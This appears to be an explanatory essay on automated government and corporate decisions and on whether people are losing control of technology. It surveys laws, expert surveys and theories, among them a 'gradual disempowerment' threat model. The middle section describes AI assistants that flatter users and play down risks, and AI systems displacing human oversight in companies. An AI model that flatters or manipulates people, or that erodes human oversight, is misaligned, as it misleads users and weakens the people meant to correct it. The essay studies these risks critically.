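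Australia is considering both wider automation of government decisions and new rules to govern it. A 2026 bill on its disability insurance scheme would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a state of mind. Lawmakers have usually left such decisions to people because no formula settles them. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, says that the bill needs much better safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review. iTnews reports that the attorney-general is developing a general framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The Robodebt royal commission had recommended better legal and ethical governance of such decisions. The Senate's attempt to restore human overrides in aged care is a narrower response to the same problem.

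In the United States, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which also gave people a right to appeal against some automated decisions. An executive order cannot overturn a state law, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to do that.

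Supporters of the order argue that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive for companies, especially small ones. But Congress has not passed a general federal law on automated decisions, so removing the state laws would leave many people with fewer rights.

### The case for fewer restrictions

Speed can matter to the people affected as well as to the organisation. A bank that notices suspicious payments at three in the morning protects its customer by freezing the card at once, even if no employee sees the case until later. Someone who has lost a job would usually rather get a correct benefit payment today than wait three weeks for a caseworker to approve it.

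Automation makes decisions cheaper and more consistent, and a law that requires a person to check every result can add errors if the program is already accurate. The British approach allows automated decisions and concentrates human effort on cases where someone objects.

Reviewing only the decisions people object to can work better than reviewing everything. Suppose a program refuses 100,000 applications, 5,000 of them wrongly. One office spends ten minutes checking each refusal, or about 16,700 hours in total. If its reviewers catch 30% of the wrong refusals, they correct 1,500. Another office reviews a refusal only when the applicant objects, and spends an hour on each. If 4,000 people object, half of them wrongly refused, and reviewers correct 80% of those errors, they fix 1,600 in 4,000 hours, about a quarter of the time.

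However, the result depends on how many wrongly refused people object. If only 500 of the 5,000 object, the second office corrects just 400 errors. Few older Australians have asked for a review of their aged care assessments, and those who stay silent may be too ill or confused to complain. Objecting must also be worthwhile, which it is not in South Africa's grant appeals, where decisions are reviewed without new evidence.

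An office can avoid relying on complaints by letting software approve claims and sending likely refusals to a person. This costs more than automating every decision, and the office may pay some claims it should have refused. Article 22 of the GDPR already allows this approach, since a refusal that a person has properly considered is not solely automated, and a national law can authorise the automated approvals.

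## Is humanity losing control of technology, or did it never have it?

Laws that restore human review are based on the disputed assumption that people were in control before computers took over the decision. Some experts think that people are losing control, and some fear that the loss could become permanent. Others say that nobody ever controlled technology, that a few people control it at everyone else's expense, or that institutions still determine how fast things change. These views conflict less than they seem to, because they are often about control by different people.

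### A narrow majority of pessimists

In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions that matter to their lives. Of the 540 who took part, 56% said no and 44% said yes (Anderson and Rainie, 2023, *The Future of Human Agency*).

The pessimists had three main reasons: the companies and governments behind the main systems gain little by giving users more control, the systems are too complex for most people to direct, and people like convenience. Paul Jones, an information scientist, recalled that people searching databases in the 1990s learned to write precise queries. Now they say a few words to a smart speaker and mostly accept the results. Few people change the default settings, although they could.

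The optimists expected customers to demand control and lawmakers to protect it. Marc Rotenberg, who runs a policy centre on AI, predicted that laws would set high standards for systems affecting people's rights, and that systems below the standard would be shut down. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, thought that AI would support, but not make, decisions about life and health that need careful judgement. Events since then have gone partly against both predictions. The EU has postponed its main oversight duties to December 2027, and Australian aged care assessors cannot change the funding level that an algorithm sets. But the predictions were for 2035, which is nine years away, so they could still come true.

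The 56% who answered no did not necessarily think control was declining. Someone who believed that people had little control in 2022, and would have just as little in 2035, should also have answered no. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, whose answer appears among the majority's, seems to have held a similar view. He expected society to keep handing decisions to complex systems because the world would be no simpler. Because the question included the words "easily" and "most", an expert who expected people to keep control of a few serious decisions, with some effort, would also have had to answer no.

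The sample is another problem. Pew and Elon invited people from their own database and call the exercise nonscientific. A random sample of 540 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, but that figure doesn't apply here because nobody knows how those who answered differ from those who didn't. People who worry about human agency may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

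Elon repeated the exercise last winter with different questions, and 386 of the more than 4,000 experts it invited responded. Anderson and Rainie (2026) report in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society within ten years. When that happens, 56% thought, AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. The match with the earlier 56% is a coincidence. The phrase is also too broad, since it covers both a satnav that influences a driver's route and a Chinese health code that could keep someone at home for two weeks.

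Loss of agency was the biggest worry in the experts' written answers, and 45% thought people would be only a little resilient or not resilient at all. Yet the experts split almost evenly on whether people would be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI. Many expected most people to accept its influence passively. If they are right, a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that people had kept control.

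Cases with a clear before and after are better evidence of eroding human control than forecasts are. Michigan's claimants faced fraud findings that no person had reviewed, and in February 2026 Britain replaced its general ban on solely automated decisions with a list of safeguards. The best counterargument is that people have always let rulers, officials and experts decide for them, or had no choice about it, as Anderson and Rainie note in the earlier study. A claimant who faced a hostile clerk in 1960 may have had no more influence than one who faces a program today, and hardly anyone has measured the difference.

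### When institutions stop needing people

Erosion would matter much more if nobody could reverse it. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that this could happen gradually, without any AI system trying to seize power. They called it "gradual disempowerment", and a version of their paper, *Position*, appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas.
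2. AI becomes better or cheaper at these things.
3. Managers and officials come under pressure to involve fewer people, and those who refuse lose out to those who agree.
4. Institutions can then thrive even if people do not, so they have less reason to serve them.
5. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, a company that has replaced its staff can spend the savings on lobbying against a law that would make it hire them back.

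A general strike could bring down a government within weeks if that government gets most of its money from taxes on wages and needs hundreds of thousands of clerks, police officers and soldiers. If it instead got most of its money from taxes on a few AI companies, and machines did most of its work, the same strike would barely affect it. People might still vote, but ministers who ignored them would risk less. States that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Many are poorly accountable to their citizens, although Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

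OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's own views, describes how the third step might look inside a company. The company's AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and invest the money, all better than people could. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong reason to stop intervening. The essay leaves open whether a few people would end up with extraordinary power or everybody would lose power.

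One critique, the blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the likely result is too much power for a few people. Even if nobody earned a wage, it contends, people would still own the companies and receive the profits, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. AI might make most films and music, but people with money would still choose what to watch. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies are also few enough to reach an agreement, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger.

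Much of this depends on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. If alignment succeeds, the post guesses that a loss of power by all humans is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people might be wise to hand many decisions to a well-aligned AI.

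Defenders of the argument answer that ownership gives people less control than this suggests. Most people with a pension have no idea what the companies it invests in are doing. A chief executive who sees that her firm is doing harm to keep up with its rivals may be unable to stop without going out of business. Whether a few hundred others have kept their power makes little practical difference to someone with no job and no shares.

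The post then builds a version of the argument that its author found more convincing than expected. In this version, many AI companies compete for customers, who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Customers who insist on the truth use AI less and fall behind. One part of this already has some support, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or actions.

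In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection, that societies in these stories slide towards disaster without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each problem worse, but not the feedback that would slow it down. People also act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of being replaced could likewise cause strikes, bans or violent conflict before AI can replace many people. Jedlička calls such a disruption a "social singularity" and thinks it could send AI development in several directions.

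Pupils got rid of England's exam algorithm in four days, which supports Jedlička's objection. The South African case supports it less, because campaigners won in court but the checks on grant applicants are still running. Strikes and boycotts also work best against institutions that need workers and customers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to decline. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, while institutions still need people.

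*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers people who survive permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic means of regaining it. Robodebt meets neither condition. Its victims lost control of their own cases but kept their influence over Australia's direction, and the government eventually ended the scheme. So far the argument for permanent disempowerment rests on reasoning about incentives, and no government depends mainly on AI.

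### Boats designed by the sea

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley (not the Lee who wrote with Demetis), thinks the whole debate starts from a mistake. In his chapter in *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (Werthner, Prem and colleagues, 2022), he criticizes "digital creationism", his term for the belief that a technology is the way it is because its designers decided so. After 40 years of writing software, he believes that existing tools and programs shape a new program more than the programmer's decisions do. Users and their culture then help determine whether it survives.

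Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copied other boats. A badly made boat sank after a voyage or two, so nobody copied it, and in this sense the sea designed the boats. Lee sees software engineers as a source of mutations in a similar evolutionary process.

People and technology also change each other, as Facebook and its users do. Lee gives users part of the blame for what Facebook became, suggesting that the company might have built something entirely different if they had been happy to pay for it. He compares steering technology to driving on roads that shift with every turn. Even if the roads stayed still, billions of people could hardly steer it together. Lee concludes that we aren't losing control of technology because "we never had control."

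Lee still thinks that society can nudge the process with incentives, penalties and education. In his view, privacy laws have achieved little because they try to change companies, while users go on clicking "accept". He expects bans on particular technologies to fail, and thinks that breaking up monopolies could backfire by speeding up the mutations. He also doubts that a human in the loop helps much, because machines are so good at influencing humans. This doubt is surprising, since he co-wrote the Vienna Manifesto, which calls for people to make every decision that could affect human rights.

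In the experiment on X, the algorithm had a lasting effect on whom people followed, which is good evidence for coevolution. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi group AI with markets and bureaucracies, as a means of reorganising relations between people. Writers on AI often predict a "Singularity", a moment when machines will transform human life. Farrell and Shalizi say it began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and was much messier than anyone could have known.

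But Lee's answer depends on a very demanding idea of control. He says that gentle nudges can turn even a supertanker. If so, people have some control over technology, and they could have more or less of it depending on their tools, even if they cannot make technology develop exactly as they like.

The comparison with boats is also imperfect, because nobody owns the sea or decides which boats it sinks, whereas a social media company chooses how its feed ranks posts, and that ranking determines which posts succeed. Some bans have also worked. When the Home Office revoked its approval of a faulty speed camera, the police could no longer use that model. Lee's argument is more convincing for a whole technology, such as social media, than for a single system with an identifiable owner.

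### Which people are in control?

Matias expected people in 2035 to argue instead about "which humans are in control", whether those humans understand what their systems do, and whether anyone will hold them to account. On this view, saying that an algorithm made a decision is incomplete, because somebody chose the algorithm, and often somebody benefits when the public forgets this. For example, a manager at Stanford's hospital blamed the vaccine algorithm, which had followed the hospital's own rules.

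Deccan Herald's *Putting AI in its place* similarly argues that people make, sell and use AI and could act differently at each step, but that the public will just try to get used to it if it sounds like a natural and unstoppable force. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, adds that the usual aim of building machines that outperform people tends to concentrate decisions in an engineering elite. A system's owners can then have firm control over it even when its users have none.

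The best evidence comes from cases where a supposed failure suited someone, such as the red health codes in Zhengzhou and, according to a judge, South Africa's income checks.

Even the people at the top may disagree about who is in charge of a technology. In early 2026, the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on the use of its AI models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* treats this as an early fight over whom a future AI workforce will obey. It accepts that the government could reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier that might cut it off, but objects to threatening to destroy the company for refusing the government's terms. If the company wins such a fight, a private firm limits what an elected government can do, whereas a government win removes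 one of the few checks on its use of AI for surveillance. People control the technology in both cases, though voters may have little say in how it is used.

Sometimes, however, the answer to Matias is that no one is in control. Waddell & Reed chose its selling algorithm before the Flash Crash but did not want the crash. Australia's health department ran the aged care algorithm without knowing how often it was wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain how this happens when one group understands a system and another is responsible for it. Identifying the owner shows whom to hold responsible, but the owner may still be unable to control the system. Kulveit and colleagues warn that competition can also narrow an owner's choices.

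### Can algorithms make decisions easier to control?

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms could also give society a kind of control it lacked. They treat discrimination as a problem of attribution, or finding out what caused an unequal result.

A manager who rejects a woman's application can usually give a respectable reason, and may believe it. No court can erase his memory of the case and have him decide again with a man's name on the application. But an investigator with access to an algorithm can run 10,000 applications through it twice, changing only the gender the second time.

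The investigator can also examine what people told the algorithm to predict, which facts they gave it and which past cases they trained it on. Kleinberg and colleagues call the humans who make these choices the "Achilles' heel" of all algorithms. Suppose a company that wants to hire good salespeople has promoted men faster than women with the same sales. An algorithm that predicts promotions will copy the bias, while one that predicts sales might not. The company had to specify which outcome to predict, so there is a record of the choice.

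Changing the gender on a form is not enough to test for discrimination, because other facts on the form can indicate gender. The usual solution is to compare men and women who are alike in everything the employer considered, but this can also hide discrimination. If the employer favours people who played football at university, men and women who played may be equally likely to be hired, as may men and women who didn't. The comparison would then show no discrimination, even if football is irrelevant to the job and far more men played it. Statisticians call this included-variable bias.

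*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people who are similarly qualified, regardless of what the employer considered or intended. If a company hires 60% of the men who would probably do the job well, but only 45% of equally promising women, it needs to justify the gap.

Their method works for human decisions too, which weakens the contrast that Kleinberg and colleagues draw. Good records can reveal bias among a company's managers even if no computer is involved, though they won't show what an individual manager was thinking. Whether a person or a machine makes the decision, it is hard to know how well the rejected applicants would have done.

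Researchers have already put the ability to rerun programs to good use, as in the study of Pennsylvania's child welfare hotline. But outsiders need access, which Houston's teachers did not have. They also need someone to act on what they find. The Dutch tax authority used nationality as a sign of risk for years. Even when it works, this kind of control belongs mainly to courts, regulators and researchers, so a rejected applicant still has to persuade one of them to investigate.

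### Institutions as the brake

The last position starts from how slowly organisations change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, its best-known defenders, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation. For example, AI may help to discover drugs much faster, while clinical trials still take years.

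Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. They disagree with some AI executives, and some of those executives' fiercest critics, who assume that a superintelligent system would overcome institutional obstacles. They also disagree with people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In medicine, Kapoor and colleagues would ask which parts of drug testing could safely go faster.

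In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in high-stakes work, use can lag behind invention by decades. They gave the example of a program that warned hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. In hospitals, it missed about two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Mistakes like this give hospitals a good reason to adopt such programs slowly.

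Recent news about AI research is the main challenge to this view. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) reports an estimate from METR, an independent research organisation, that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated its predictions on 10 November, the day Kapoor and colleagues published their essay. It expects AI to outperform leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate virtually all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

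Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI is improving much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The forecasts also concern AI's future abilities rather than its adoption. An insurer with a program that could do all its office work would still have to connect it to old records, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

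Slow institutions do not guarantee control, though. The Uber case shows that they can be as slow to correct a harmful system as to adopt a useful one. Staff can also adopt new tools before their employers do, because a caseworker can start using an AI assistant without a new law or computer system.

### Where the disagreement is real

Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a machine-learning model. Applicants can no longer explain their circumstances to anyone, so they have lost some control. The bank's directors have gained some, because hundreds of officers no longer interpret the lending policy in their own ways. Regulators with access to the model can test it for bias more easily than they could test the officers. If most other banks buy similar models, the same people may be refused loans by all of them, although no bank intended this.

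Almost every position is correct about part of this case. Applicants are losing control, particular people at the bank have it, and no one has it across the whole market. Asking whether "humanity" has lost control of lending would hide these differences.

Even when everyone says whose control they mean, three disagreements remain. Those who think control is eroding believe that people used to have more of it, while Lee denies that there was much to lose. Kulveit and colleagues think that competition could eventually take power even from the owners, but their critics think the owners would keep it. The third disagreement is over whether institutions will slow the use of AI or lose the chance to, if it advances as fast as some forecasters expect. Demetis and Lee, who see people as the technology's tools, would presumably expect institutions to lose the chance.

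Each position would gain or lose support from different observations.

| Position | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control is eroding | As automation spreads, people get fewer known errors corrected | They get as many corrected as before, or more |
| The loss could become permanent | Governments that need fewer workers and taxpayers serve citizens worse, and majorities fail to remove systems they oppose | Such governments serve citizens as well as before |
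| No one ever had control | A technology develops in much the same way whatever lawmakers and owners decide | Countries with different rules end up with lastingly different technologies |
| Particular people are in control | New owners or ministers change what a system does, in the way they intended | They try to change it and cannot |
| Institutions set the pace | Years still pass between a big advance in AI and its use in serious decisions | Serious uses spread within months, before laws and staff adapt |
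| Algorithms expose bias | Outsiders with access find and fix more bias in algorithms than in people | They miss it, or find it and nothing changes |

Some of this evidence already exists. Britain's tracing app and China's health codes were responses to the same virus but left people very different amounts of freedom. That counts against the idea that technology develops the same way whatever governments choose. Other evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A benefits office could plant the same kinds of error in its files every year and record how many its staff and claimants managed to get corrected.
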